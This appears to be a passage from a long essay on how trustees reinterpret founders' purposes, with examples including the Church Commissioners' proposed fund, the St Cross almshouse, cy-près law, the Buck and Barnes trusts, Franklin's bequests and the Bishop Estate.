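The Church Commissioners replied on the law on 19 January 2026, in a letter reproduced in Anglican Ink's *The Church Commissioners for England responds to parliamentarians’ letter*. They say the new fund fits one of the Church's five "marks of mission", to transform unjust structures of society. They deny that it amounts to reparations, since it would not pay the descendants of enslaved people as such. They add that their investment record has greatly increased the money available to parishes, with distributions doubling since 2019.

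The last point is true but does not settle the question, because investing well does not give trustees the right to choose a new purpose. The first point is stronger, because the charity's purpose is broad enough that it can plausibly include work against injustice. The charity's entry in the Charity Commission's public register, *Church Commissioners for England*, describes its work as promoting the Church's mission and ministry, "especially by supporting poorer dioceses". But the entry also lists items such as bishops' costs, clergy pensions and closed churches, and nothing in the list resembles an international grant-making fund.

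The Commissioners' choice of legal route also suggests some doubt about whether the fund falls within the charity's purposes. In July 2025 Marsha De Cordova, the MP who answers for them in the House of Commons, said they intended to ask the Charity Commission to authorise the payment under section 106 of the Charities Act 2011, according to Westminster Brief. That section lets a charity make a payment it feels morally obliged to make but otherwise has no power to make. If the fund clearly fell within those purposes, the Commissioners would hardly need the section. But they may only want protection against a lawsuit, and the section does allow a charity to act on a moral obligation that its founders never considered.

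The sum is less than 1% of the endowment. At a 4% payout it would provide £4 million a year, compared with the £282 million that the Commissioners spent on charitable work in 2025, not counting pensions and redress for abuse. The precedent matters more than the amount. A broad purpose has kept the Church's endowments useful, unlike an endowment tied to an empty caravanserai, but it also lets the trustees decide much of what the purpose means.

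The Commissioners had hoped to set up the new body by the end of 2025 but missed that date. In April 2026 De Cordova told MPs that the Commissioners were still preparing their application, according to Church in Parliament's *Church Commissioners Questions* (2026). Mullally reaffirmed the commitment in July, on a visit to a castle in Ghana where traders had held enslaved people. Christian Today's *Church vows to plough on with Project Spire* reports that in September De Cordova again said the Church would go ahead.

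Christian Today's *Church warden and rector lead legal challenge* reports that by October Bijan Omrani, a churchwarden in the diocese of Exeter, and Jamie Franklin, a rector in the diocese of Winchester, had asked the Charity Commission for permission to start a legal challenge. The Missouri parents had no comparable way to bypass their attorney general. The Charity Commission would decide both whether the two men may sue and, once the Church Commissioners apply, whether the Commissioners may make the payment.

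## Changing a dead founder's purpose: English charities and the cy-près doctrine

The Charity Commission was created partly because of a scandal at an almshouse. Around 1136 Bishop Henry de Blois founded the Hospital of St Cross outside Winchester, when "hospital" could mean any house for the needy. According to the Victoria County History's *Hospitals* (1903), he provided for thirteen poor men too weak to get up without help, and a daily dinner for a hundred others. The bishops of Winchester came to appoint the master who ran it.

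Masters were robbing the hospital by the fourteenth century. One bishop appointed his young nephew, who stripped the estates. The great hall collapsed, and the thirteen men had to look for shelter elsewhere. A later bishop, William of Wykeham, spent seven years pursuing four past and present masters before one of them swore to provide accounts.

Later masters found a way to take the money openly. In 1696, after a claim that the hospital's records had burnt, the master drew up a "customary", a statement of how the hospital had always worked, and the bishop approved it. The customary entitled the master to any income left after he had looked after the poor and repaired the buildings.

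### How an honest account can hide capture

Suppose the deed of the invented farm had given the poor a fixed $400,000 a year instead of the farm's income. At first this would make no difference, because the farm earns exactly $400,000 a year after costs. But if rents and costs both rose by 2% a year, in a century the farm would earn $2.9 million a year after costs. The poor would still get $400,000, or 14% of it, and the trustees could keep $2.5 million. An auditor who compared the accounts with the deed would find that the poor had received the full amount due.

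St Cross fed and housed its men, so its costs rose with prices, but much more slowly than its income from land. Francis North's father, the bishop, appointed him master in 1808. Fishman (2005), in *Charity Scandals as a Catalyst of Legal Change and Literary Imagination*, puts the hospital's yearly expenses at a little over £1,000. Estimates of the total North took in nearly half a century range from £45,000 to £305,700, and one of the more cautious estimates is £2,000 to £3,000 a year. He kept the post after 1827, when he became Earl of Guilford and inherited estates worth £18,000 a year.

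Much of his money came from "fines", lump sums that tenants paid for a new lease in return for a low rent afterwards. The hospital received the rent, and he kept most of the fine. Each lease named one, two or three people and lasted until the last of them died. A lease for one life cost two years' rent, one for two lives cost eight, and one for three lives cost sixteen. The longest leases therefore paid him best, while a later master might have to wait for three people to die before he could raise the rent.

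In 1843 Guilford renewed the lease of an estate with a market rent of £2,000 a year. The tenant paid an upfront fine of £13,000, of which Guilford kept £10,706, while the hospital still received £5 or £6 a year. The "double-rent" leases on Ottoman waqf property worked much the same way.

Guilford spent £6,000 on repairs to the hospital, raised the men's allowances and paid for a doctor, although at his suggestion the bishop cut the number of outsiders who received food to twenty. Government inspectors found the premises in excellent condition in 1837. They also agreed with him that higher allowances would only give idle men new reasons to be dissatisfied.

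A retired clergyman, Henry Holloway, stopped Guilford. Holloway's parish paid £260 a year in tithes to the master but had no curate of its own. He wrote repeatedly to the newspapers, and in 1849 Parliament asked for an inquiry and the attorney general sued. In August 1853 the judge, Sir John Romilly, called the customary "barefaced and shameless". But Romilly ordered Guilford to repay only the fines he had received since 1849, because the attorney general had not asked for the rest.

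Those fines came to about £1,108. Guilford also paid £2,587 for repairs, but the hospital had to pay £6,000 in legal costs, so winning the case left it roughly £2,300 worse off at first. The gains came slowly because the judge let the existing leases stand. A new scheme put fifteen trustees in charge, limited new leases to 21 years and gave the master a salary of £250. St Cross now houses up to 25 elderly men and had an income of £981,364 in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Hospital of St Cross and Almshouse of Noble Poverty*.

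Anthony Trollope, whose novel *The Warden* drew on the case, was gentler than the newspapers. He thought it natural for a man to accept the income of his post "without much inquiry". This is plausible, and it makes this kind of capture harder to prevent, because trustees can take the money without believing they are stealing it.

### Brougham's inquiry and the Charity Commission

Henry Brougham, a lawyer and reforming politician, had been attacking such abuses since 1816. He hoped that recovered endowments could pay for schools for the poor. Parliament agreed to an inquiry, but until 1831 it exempted charities that had a "visitor", the person officially responsible for inspecting them. Some of the worst abuses were in charities whose visitors did not inspect them.

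Over two decades the commissioners investigated nearly 30,000 charities, filled forty volumes and spent £250,000. They had examined 26,751 charities by 1834. They referred about 400 to the attorney general, and another 2,100 were reformed in some way. Together these make up less than a tenth of the total, which suggests that serious abuse was not typical. The true share of abused charities was probably higher, since the inquiry's own inspectors approved of Guilford's management.

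Some of the problems the commissioners found came from the deeds. A founder in Hereford had endowed an almshouse for "four poor men", but by 1836 the only residents were the widows of four former almsmen. The patron, a Mr Lewis, decided that he could not lawfully support women, appointed four men and tried to evict the widows, who locked the doors and appeared armed at the upper windows. He could not pay the men either, because they did not live in the almshouse, so he kept the money. The commissioners told him to pay the men and let the widows stay until they died.

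Changing a deed normally required an application to Chancery, the court that dealt with trusts. Mealing's *The British Charity Commission and the Cy-pres Doctrine, 1853-94* puts the cost of an application at about £50. Of the 28,840 charities reported in 1850, 22,760, or nearly four in five, had incomes below £30 a year, so applying would have cost them more than a year's income.

The St Cross and Rochester Cathedral school scandals helped persuade Parliament to create a permanent Charity Commission in 1853, after ten earlier attempts had failed. The Commission could investigate trustees and give them free advice. It could not audit their accounts, and it could redirect a charity's money only by asking Chancery or Parliament. In sixteen years Parliament passed eighteen of the Commission's schemes, because some local interest opposed almost every change. One of the eighteen lost a clause that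 would have let Etwall Hospital serve a wider area, which left £3,000 a year for 58 labourers.

In 1860 Parliament gave the Commission a share of Chancery's powers, but if a charity had an income of £50 or more, the Commission could use them only after a majority of the trustees applied. A trustee in Guilford's position had no reason to apply. The Commission was still much more useful than the court. It issued 3,056 orders in ten years, while Chancery received 90 applications, but most of the orders dealt with routine matters such as replacing trustees.

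### Who lost by the later reforms

The Endowed Schools Act 1869 went much further by letting three commissioners redirect school endowments without regard to the founder's wishes. Many founders had left money to teach poor boys Latin and Greek for free, and by the nineteenth century some of their schools had a paid master and almost no pupils. With the trustees' consent, the commissioners could also take over endowments for doles, small regular handouts to the poor. They completed 235 schemes before the Charity Commission took over their work in 1874.

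Girls gained, because the Act required the commissioners to extend endowments to them where possible. Rochester's school got a broader governing body, new buildings and running water. But schemes under the Act often replaced free places with fees and competitive scholarships. Poor local boys lost places that founders had meant for them, and middle-class boys, who had usually been taught better beforehand, were more likely to win the scholarships.

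The City of London Parochial Charities Act 1883 dealt with a different problem, endowments whose beneficiaries had moved away. Offices were replacing homes in the City, the old centre of London. James Bryce, the MP behind the reform, told Parliament that the population had fallen from 112,000 to 52,000 in twenty years, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The City still had 108 parishes, some with hardly any residents but caretakers. The parishes' charities saw their income rise from £67,000 in 1865 to £117,000 in 1880, according to a later debate in Hansard. The 1880 income came to more than £2 per resident, about a twentieth of a skilled builder's annual earnings earlier in the century.

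Some of the charity money was meant for sermons on the defeat of the Spanish Armada, for ransoming captives from North Africa or for firewood to burn heretics. In 1883 an MP complained that at least £10,000 a year went on doles, according to Hansard. Trustees also spent charity money on lavish meals for themselves and their friends, according to *Westminster Abbey*, a page on the history of one City parish's charities.

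Bryce planned to keep the purposes that were still useful and spend the surplus on charity anywhere in London. The five largest parishes kept their own funds, and the rest went into a common one. The people who had been living on doles and the trustees who had been eating the dinners lost out, while poor Londoners outside the City gained. The fund is now called Trust for London, and 59.8% of its income goes to a central fund and 40.2% to one for churches, according to the Diocese of London's *City Churches Grants Committee*.

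### Should the dead be obeyed?

Reformers called founders' continuing control over property the "dead hand". The French official Turgot made the classic case against it in 1757, in an article for the *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders cannot foresee what later generations will need, and cannot pass on their zeal to the people who manage their money. If everyone who ever lived had a permanent tomb, he wrote, the living would eventually have to dig up the graves to grow food. He concluded that governments could change old endowments or abolish them.

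John Stuart Mill valued endowments because they could support ideas that neither the government nor the majority would pay for. He wanted the state to follow founders' terms for a time, but in 1869 he accepted that it should be free to revise them after forty or a hundred years. Arthur Hobhouse, a lawyer who served on the Charity Commission and helped run the schools reform, thought this gave founders too much control. In his book *The Dead Hand* (1880), he complained that the law considered dead founders and not the living public. The politician Robert Lowe suggested letting the state revise the terms freely after only 21 years.

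Defenders of founders replied that people would stop giving if they expected others to ignore their wishes. The American chief justice John Marshall had written in the Dartmouth College case of 1819 that "one great inducement" to give is the belief that the terms will never change.

American history gives some evidence against this, at least for moderate changes. Tait reports in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving* that courts in about ten of the fifteen states that had considered cy-près by 1860 rejected it. Another 21 jurisdictions applied it for the first time between 1900 and 1949, when Carnegie, Rockefeller and other industrialists were giving on an unprecedented scale. Giving grew mostly because of their fortunes, but the prospect of cy-près evidently did not stop that growth.

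In Istanbul after 1926, by contrast, few people founded endowments until the law offered better terms. Donors probably fear losing their endowment to the state much more than they fear that a court will update its purpose a century later.

The other main defence was that reformers took money from the poor. Jesse Collings, a Birmingham politician, told a parliamentary committee in 1894 that the Charity Commission was robbing the poor to educate the middle and upper classes. The Campden Charities in Kensington, whose income had grown from £10 to £3,600 a year, provided some evidence for this. They included a gift from Lady Campden, who in 1634 had left half of it to the poorest people in the area and half for apprenticing poor boys. The Commission proposed to spend half of the charities' combined income on education.

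Reformers answered that doles harmed recipients by encouraging dependence. Some could not follow this principle themselves. At a meeting of the Charity Organisation Society, the main group promoting "scientific" charity, one member gave an old woman sixpence while the chairman was explaining why they should not help her, and later wept with remorse.

Collings was right about Kensington and many of the schools. At St Cross, however, the reformers redirected money from an earl to an almshouse. A founder's terms can protect the poor from reformers, but those at St Cross did little to protect them from a master whom nobody checked.

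### Cy-près, step by step

Cy-près began as a way to save gifts that would otherwise fail. In an English case of the 1750s, a man had left £1,200 for teaching Jewish law, a purpose the courts considered unlawful. The king, who then had his own power to redirect such gifts, used £1,000 of it to have foundlings taught Christianity. American judges knew of this royal power, and it was one reason many of them rejected cy-près at first.

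English judges were usually more careful, but they allowed some large changes. Thomas Betton had left money to free British slaves held by the Turks, and by 1844 the fund had an income of £3,500 a year but there were no slaves to free. The court gave half of the income to Church of England schools. In 1881 the judge Sir George Jessel approved the Campden scheme, ruling that a purpose could change once it could no longer be carried out "beneficially". A 1910 judgment tightened the test again by requiring that the need for a change be real and not manufactured.

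Parliament loosened the cy-près doctrine in 1960. English law now allows a change of purpose when the old one is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, given the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions.

In the United States, cy-près usually works as follows:

1. The trustees ask a court to change the terms and notify the state's attorney general, who may support or oppose them.
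2. The court checks that there is a valid charitable trust and that its purpose has failed.
3. The court asks whether the founder had a "general charitable intent", a wish to do good that went beyond the exact purpose in the deed. If not, the property usually goes to the founder's heirs.
4. The court chooses a new purpose.

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000, relaxes three of the tests. Thirty-one states had adopted it by 2015.

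| Question for the court | Traditional rule | Uniform Trust Code |
|---|---|---|
| Has the purpose failed? | It must be unlawful, impossible or impracticable | It may also be "wasteful" |
| Did the founder have a general charitable intent? | The court looks for evidence | The court presumes so |
| What should the new purpose be? | As near as possible to the old one | Consistent with the founder's charitable purposes |

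A court's finding about intent can determine whether the property stays with charity. If a reservoir flooded the town in the invented example, a court could let the farm feed the poor of the next town if it found general intent, or give the farm to the founder's great-grandchildren if it found none. Gary describes two real cases with opposite outcomes in *Restricted Charitable Gifts*. Courts struck out a whites-only rule for a park in Georgia, decided that the founder would not have wanted an integrated park, and gave the land to his heirs. A Maryland court struck out a similar rule from a gift to a nursing home and let the home keep the money.

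Judges often have to guess what a dead person would have wanted. Fisk University in Tennessee was short of money and wanted to sell a share in 101 artworks that the painter Georgia O'Keeffe had given it on condition that it never sell them. One court decided that O'Keeffe had only a specific intent, but an appeal court found a general intent to promote the study of art in the South. After six years of litigation, Fisk got permission to sell a half share for $30 million.

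### The Buck Trust: too much money in one county

Beryl Buck left a bequest for the needy of Marin County and other charitable purposes there. When it had grown to $400 million, the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked to spend some of it in four other Bay Area counties. The foundation relied on what the law professor John Simon called "posthumous surprise", the idea that Buck would have written different terms if she had known how much she was giving.

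The trial lasted six months and produced nearly 15,000 pages of transcript. Forty-six "objector beneficiaries" asked to take part, and the foundation's opponents blamed any inefficiency on its poor management. In 1986 the court refused the foundation's request to change the purpose, ruling that inefficient philanthropy is not the same as an impracticable purpose. The foundation resigned, and a new one took over.

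When an endowment's success would have surprised its founder, it is reasonable to ask what the founder would have wanted. But almost any endowment that does very well would surprise its founder, so a rule based on surprise would leave successful endowments permanently open to challenge. Buck's will also set no limit on how much the county could receive.

The case helped persuade reformers to add "wasteful" to the Uniform Trust Code, though the new word may not have changed the result. Under guidance from the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, money is wasted when it far exceeds what the purpose needs, and finding a better use for it is not enough to show waste. A judge who believed Marin could spend $400 million effectively could have refused again.

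The judge did soften the restriction by directing part of the money to three large projects in Marin, including a centre for research on ageing whose findings could benefit people anywhere. The arrangement did little for the poor of Oakland or San Francisco who needed help at the time.

### The Barnes Foundation: moving the pictures

A court can also use a related doctrine called deviation. Brody explains that cy-près changes the end a charity serves, while deviation changes the means. Replacing the invented farm's cabbages with apples would be a deviation, but feeding the poor of another town would need cy-près. Deviation is easier to get because the trustees only have to show that circumstances the founder did not anticipate are hindering the charity's purpose, not that the purpose has failed.

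Albert Barnes, who had made a fortune from an antiseptic, set up a foundation in 1922 to teach art in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His collection included 181 paintings by Renoir and 69 by Cézanne. The deed said that after his death the pictures must stay exactly where they hung, and it forbade the trustees to lend or sell them. It also gave Lincoln University, a historically Black university, the right to nominate four of the five trustees.

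By 2002 the endowment was nearly exhausted, partly because of lawsuits and partly because the deed had restricted how the trustees could invest. The trustees asked a court to let them move the collection to central Philadelphia and expand the board to fifteen. Three large foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed. In 2004 the judge allowed the move as a deviation. He treated the Merion building as a means to the foundation's purpose, and found that selling other assets would not raise enough money to save the foundation there. The new museum opened in 2012, with the pictures arranged as Barnes had left them.

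It is debatable whether the building was only a means. Barnes had designed the galleries as part of his teaching, and he disliked Philadelphia's art establishment, which now gained influence over his collection. Lincoln went from nominating most of the board to nominating a minority. But a bankrupt foundation could not have taught anyone, and many more people can now see the pictures.

Buck's terms survived because her endowment had plenty of money, while Barnes's were changed because his had too little. Trustees who want to escape a restriction may therefore benefit from running short of money, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they tried hard enough to avoid the shortfall. The Barnes trustees may well have had no better option, but the attorney general, the official best placed to test their case, supported them. The court allowed a few students to offer arguments but did not make them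 parties, and later dismissed a challenge by neighbours and former students because they lacked standing.

### Who may enforce the deed

Brody gives a reason for keeping donors out of court as well. A restricted gift is meant to benefit the public, and the property no longer belongs to the donor, even though the gift resembles a contract between the donor and the charity. Heirs may also have their own motives, especially if they would inherit when a gift fails. Some have sued anyway, as the Robertson family did over its gift to Princeton. Elon Musk has used a similar argument against Sam Altman and OpenAI.

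In theory, an attorney general avoids these problems by representing everyone. But in nineteenth-century England he usually waited for a private person to bring him a complaint, and that person had to pay the costs if the case failed. Fishman describes complainants ruined by delays. England responded by creating a permanent regulator, the Charity Commission, which could investigate on its own initiative and can now also let an interested person sue. Most American states still rely on the attorney general, despite the problems in the Hershey case.

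When trustees ask for cy-près, the attorney general is often the only person who can oppose them on the public's behalf. The people who might benefit from a change cannot start a case themselves. The University of California and three counties asked to join the Buck case to argue for a change, but could not have started it.

Recent scholars mostly want to make deeds easier to change. Tait argues that donors' wishes should count for less and that restrictions should expire, because donors have already had much of their reward by the time they die, through tax breaks, status and the pleasure of giving. Gary wants courts to give more weight to public benefit, which may differ from what the donor or the trustees prefer. She also cites a proposal by the law professor Alex Johnson to apply the current rules for a fixed period, roughly as long as a private trust could traditionally last, and then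 let courts make much wider changes.

Johnson's proposal resembles Mill's and is probably the easiest to defend. It respects founders' wishes for about as long as they could hope to foresee events, and it would eventually have loosened Buck's restriction without anyone having to prove what she would have wanted. But a court with wider powers would depend even more on trustees and an attorney general to tell it what the public needs. The Uniform Trust Code already lets a trustee end a trust worth less than $50,000 without going to court, if he decides that it is not worth the cost of running. This saves legal fees that could consume the whole fund, as Chancery suits once did, but it leaves the decision to the trustee, whom the deed was meant to restrain.

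## Benjamin Franklin's two funds: a 200-year experiment

Benjamin Franklin, the American printer, scientist and statesman, left two bequests whose terms were to run for 200 years, twice as long as John Stuart Mill thought any founder's terms should bind. In a codicil (a supplement) added to his will in June 1789, ten months before he died, he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his fortune. The cities were to lend the money to young tradesmen and let the interest build up until the 1990s. Because two sets of trustees worked under the same terms, the funds allow a comparison that is rare in the history of endowments, though only between two cases.

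The plan grew out of a parody that the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote in 1785, in which a character much like Franklin leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him for a great idea, according to DeLeon's Philadelphia newspaper column *Divvying Up Ben* (1993).

### The terms and the projection

Two friends had once lent Franklin the money to set up as a printer, and he wanted to do the same for others. A borrower had to be a married tradesman under 25 who had served an apprenticeship in the city, with two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan. He could borrow between £15 and £60 at 5% interest, and had to repay a tenth of the principal each year. The managers would lend the repayments to new borrowers. The managers were the selectmen, who ran the town, and the ministers of three churches in Boston, and the city government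 in Philadelphia. Franklin expected them all to work without pay.

Philadelphia Reflections' *Franklin Teaches Investing to Boston and Philadelphia* reproduces the codicil, including his forecast for each city:

1. After 100 years at 5%, £1,000 becomes about £131,000 (1,000 × 1.05^100 is 131,501).
2. The city spends £100,000 of this on public works, such as bridges, aqueducts and baths.
3. The other £31,000 goes out on loan for another 100 years, multiplies by 131 again and becomes £4,061,000.
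4. The city receives £1,061,000 and the state £3 million, to spend as they choose.

The forecast had no margin for error because the deed fixed the rate, so a loan could normally earn at most 5%, and any default, expense or idle month would lower the average. Franklin did take precautions. Yenawine, in *Benjamin Franklin and the Invention of Microfinance*, points to the guarantors, the record books that managers had to keep, and the rule that borrowers repay in silver or gold coin instead of paper money. Franklin also admitted in the codicil that he might be flattering himself with "a vain fancy".

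### What the funds held

The figures for the first 100 years come from Chase's *Some Great Trusts in the United States*, written in 1897. Those for the second 100 years come from a Massachusetts court and The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*. American prices were about the same in 1890 as in 1790, but were roughly fourteen times as high by 1990.

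| | Franklin's forecast | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $4,444 | $4,444 | $4,444 |
| After 100 years | $581,640 | $391,169 | $87,600 |
| In 1990 prices | $8.1 million | $5.5 million | $1.2 million |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |
| In 1990 prices | $250 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Small differences in annual growth explain the large gaps after a century. In *The Franklin Trust*, Vierling (1923) calculated that Boston's fund had grown by 4.46% a year instead of 5%, and it ended up a third short. Philadelphia's grew by about 3% a year and ended up 85% short, close to what the invented farm would lose in a century if its trustee diverted two percentage points a year.

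The funds look even worse after 200 years, but this is partly because both cities had paid out about three-quarters of the money in between. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, compares the $36 million that Franklin forecast for the two cities with the $6.5 million they had in 1991. That comparison ignores inflation. After adjusting for it, the funds reached between 1% and 2% of the forecast.

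### Bad debts and missing borrowers

In 1837 a committee of Philadelphia's council examined the city's fund. The fund had lent money to 193 people, mostly $260 each, and 112 of them still owed money. All but three of the 112 were behind on their payments, and those three had borrowed within the past year. Nineteen had never paid anything, though some of their loans were 34 years old. The managers had also waited so long to sue that 58 of the debts might no longer be enforceable. On paper the fund was worth $23,627, but the committee thought its real value was closer to the $16,192 the fund had collected over the past ten years. At 5% interest, it should have held nearly $40,000 by then.

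Boston's managers pursued guarantors for repayment, which protected the money but discouraged borrowing. Between 1811 and 1836 they made 91 loans, and guarantors had to repay at least 50 of them in whole or part. The fund's treasurer, William Minot, wrote that applicants now had trouble finding anyone to sign for them. By then Boston was making about one loan a year. The cash waqfs of Bursa had avoided this problem by taking a borrower's house as security, but a 24-year-old just out of his apprenticeship rarely had one.

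The borrowers described in the deed were also disappearing. Fewer young men served formal apprenticeships, and factories were replacing the small workshops that Franklin's loans were supposed to start. Boston made its last loan to a tradesman in 1886. In Philadelphia, a committee found in 1873 that the $300 limit was too low to attract borrowers (Carosa 2017, *Ben Franklin Trusts*).

Some loans worked as Franklin had hoped. HistoryNet mentions Charles Wells, a bricklayer who borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831, and Liberty Browne, a silversmith who borrowed $319 and later led one of Philadelphia's councils. Both men later served in the city governments that managed the funds.

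### Why Boston pulled ahead

At the end of 1836 the two funds were almost level on paper, with $24,326 in Boston and $23,627 in Philadelphia. Boston's had grown by only 3.8% a year until then, and Minot conceded that nobody had taken much care of it for the first 25 years. Over the next half-century it grew by about 5.3% a year.

The main reason was that Boston had largely stopped lending to tradesmen. From 1827 the managers kept most of the money with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, which Yenawine described to DeLeon as "a savings company for the rich". It paid about 5⅓%, more than the tradesmen did, and the managers didn't have to chase individual borrowers for payment. By 1836 loans made up less than 6% of the fund. Boston's managers therefore came close to Franklin's forecast by giving up most of the lending he had intended.

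Yenawine thought Philadelphia's lending was truer to Franklin's wishes. That judgment is generous, because the managers let 58 debts lapse, and the money they failed to collect could not be lent to later apprentices.

A Boston banker quoted in *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) instead credited his city's lead to "keeping the politicians out". But Boston's aldermen helped manage the fund for most of the nineteenth century. According to HistoryNet, officials in both cities diverted large sums, to pay public debt in Philadelphia and to put up buildings in Boston. Boston's fund was probably protected by having most of its money in an outside company, where the managers had few decisions to make.

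Philadelphia eventually tried to separate its trusts from its politicians. In 1869, citizens who blamed mismanagement on frequent changes of government persuaded the authorities to create a separate Board of Directors of City Trusts. Chase noticed more careful management by the 1890s.

### The lawsuits of the first payout

In 1891, when the first payout was due, Franklin's descendants sued to get the money for themselves. They lost in both cities, but the case delayed Boston's payout until 1894. The city then argued for a decade over who had the authority to spend it. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, one board of managers held no meetings for almost three years. In 1903 the state's highest court ruled that the aldermen had never lawfully succeeded the selectmen as managers, although they had acted as managers for eighty years. The court appointed nine new managers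 to serve with the ministers.

Boston finally used the money to build a trade school, the Franklin Union, which opened in 1908. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, had matched the gift with $408,396.48. Boston's workers went without the classes for many years because of the delay, but the fund kept earning interest. Philadelphia planned to spend its share on an art gallery but later gave $133,076 to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum, according to *The Last Page*.

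### The second century

Boston kept $102,446 for the second hundred years, and Philadelphia kept about $39,000. Boston's remainder had grown to $4.6 million by 1991. Vierling estimated in 1923 that it would reach $7.2 million by then if it kept growing at its old rate, or $2.9 million at a cautious 3.5%.

Philadelphia's fund did better this time, growing by nearly 5% a year from 1907, compared with about 4% for Boston's from 1894. Carosa writes that Boston's fund was five times as large as Philadelphia's by about 1940 but only twice as large by 1990. During those fifty years, Philadelphia made mostly home mortgage loans.

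Boston moved into a mix of securities in 1931, and its fund was worth $1,578,098 in 1959. Later managers returned to lending, but to medical students instead of tradesmen. Mental Floss reports that more than 7,000 of these students borrowed from the fund between 1960 and 1990. The fund almost tripled between 1959 and 1991, but prices rose to more than four and a half times their 1959 level, so it lost over a third of its real value. Student loans at low fixed rates may explain the loss, since three-quarters of the fund was out on loan at the end. However, Philadelphia's mortgages presumably had some of the same weakness.

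People also tried to end Boston's trust early. In 1958 the state legislature voted to give the whole fund to the trade school, subject to a court's approval. The school's managers argued that the trust had lost its purpose because nobody could make the loans any more. In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts refused, reasoning that Franklin had also wanted to make a gift to the people of 1991 and that this purpose had not failed. In 1978 the judges advised against a bill that would have given the money to Boston University, saying that only a court may apply cy-près.

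These decisions protected people who could not defend themselves, since many of them had not been born. Without the court, the living would twice have spent money meant for these later beneficiaries.

### What the cities did with it

Franklin put no restrictions on the final payout, "not presuming to carry my views farther", so both cities could spend the money as they chose without breaking his terms. Philadelphia's mayor, Wilson Goode, suggested a party with the singers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. The city then planned to spend its share, about $520,000, on attracting tourists. After a public outcry it took advice from a panel of Franklin scholars, and in 1993 a judge approved a fund to help recent high-school graduates enter trades, crafts and applied sciences. By 1998 its administrators were using the money for scholarships for students going to college in the sciences, a shift away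 from trades and crafts.

Pennsylvania received about $1.7 million. Los Angeles Times' *Ben Franklin’s Bequest Helps Students Pay for College* reports that the state split the money between the Franklin Institute and a network of community foundations. The institute put its $850,000 towards a new wing. The foundations put their half into permanent endowments, although Franklin had asked for his fund to last 200 years. One of these endowments, described in Scranton Area Foundation's *Ben Franklin Trust Fund*, is for education.

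In Boston, the trade school, the city and the state fought over the fund until the state's highest court ruled in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) that the money belonged to the city and the state. The school had 300 students, most of them poor, and had been counting on the money for decades. Nealon (1993) quotes a state lawyer who welcomed the ruling because it would show donors "that their wishes will be carried out". The legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school.

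Both cities therefore came fairly close to Franklin's aim of helping young people into skilled work. Neither went back to his method of lending, in which each borrower's repayments would set up the next. A repaid loan could have helped several people in turn with the money a scholarship spends on one student. But after two centuries of trying to find suitable borrowers, the cities had good reason to prefer a school to more lending.

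### Thellusson's will

A private fortune left to grow in the same way as Franklin's funds alarmed Parliament, although Franklin's own forecast worried nobody. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left most of his estate, including more than £600,000 in money and investments, to accumulate untouched. His trustees were to wait until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then divide the fund among his senior male heirs. Contemporaries calculated that it would reach at least £19 million, and perhaps £32 million, and feared that one family would become dangerously rich.

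The courts upheld Thellusson's will. Topham explains in *The Rule Against Accumulation* that English law already limited how long an owner could tie up property, but did not separately limit how long the income could be saved up. Parliament created such a limit in the Accumulations Act 1800, too late to stop Thellusson's accumulation. The limit was usually 21 years after the founder's death, with exceptions such as saving up a sum for children. Franklin's century-long accumulations would have far exceeded it, but the Act covered only Great Britain.

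The last of the lives ended in 1856, and the family went to court over who the heirs were. In 1859 the House of Lords chose two heirs. *Thellusson v Woodford* reports that, because of heavy expenses, they inherited little more than Thellusson had left. Over the 59 years to 1856, £600,000 would have grown to £10.7 million at 5% a year, or to £3.4 million at 3%.

When a fund pays a legal bill, it loses the fee and everything the fee would have earned. If the fund grows at 5%, spending $1,000 on lawyers in year 10 leaves it $81,000 smaller in year 100, while spending the same amount in year 90 leaves it only $1,600 smaller. Delay can do as much damage if the money sits idle, because fourteen years without interest halve the final sum, whenever they occur. Costs that recur every year, like the diversions on the invented farm, do even more damage.

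Thellusson's fund ended up hardly larger than it began, so costs and losses must have consumed almost the entire return for six decades. At 4%, the return would have been £24,000 a year at the outset. That seems too much for Chancery legal fees alone, so poor investments or management were probably also responsible.

The heirs had good reason to keep suing, because each stood to gain a fortune. Franklin's apprentices had no personal share to fight for, and nobody seems to have pressed their case while Philadelphia's managers let the debts expire.

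## Trustees without an effective auditor: the Bishop Estate and the Indian trust accounts

Franklin's managers could neglect his apprentices partly because nobody knew who the apprentices would be. The beneficiaries of the Bishop Estate in Hawaii, and of the accounts that the US government keeps for individual Native Americans, were mostly alive and easy to name, but they still could not find out what their trustees were doing.

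Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, was the last direct descendant of Kamehameha I, the king who united the Hawaiian islands. According to Kamehameha Schools' *Annual Report*, she had seen the Native Hawaiian population fall rapidly, and left about 375,000 acres to found schools. The Kamehameha Schools date from 1887, and the trust that pays for them was long known as the Bishop Estate. By the mid-1990s, estimates of the trust's value ranged from $5 billion to $10 billion.

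### A seat that politicians wanted

The princess's will directed the justices of Hawaii's supreme court to choose new trustees. This was sensible in 1884, when that court heard all disputes about wills and estates. Later, such cases began in a lower court and reached the justices only on appeal. The justices continued to choose the trustees, but said they did so as private individuals.

King, Kekumano and colleagues (1997) call this distinction "a dodge" in their newspaper essay *Broken Trust*. They point out that the estate had come before the supreme court at least 18 times in 13 years. A justice who ruled against a trustee might be admitting that he had chosen badly, and could even be personally liable for the harm.

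The essay describes how a seat on the board became part of the state's politics:

1. Leaders of the legislature helped choose the members of a commission that drew up shortlists for the supreme court.
2. The governor appointed a justice from each shortlist, and the state senate confirmed the choice.
3. The justices chose the estate's trustees, who each earned about $900,000 a year.
4. The trustees controlled jobs and contracts that they could give to other people in politics.

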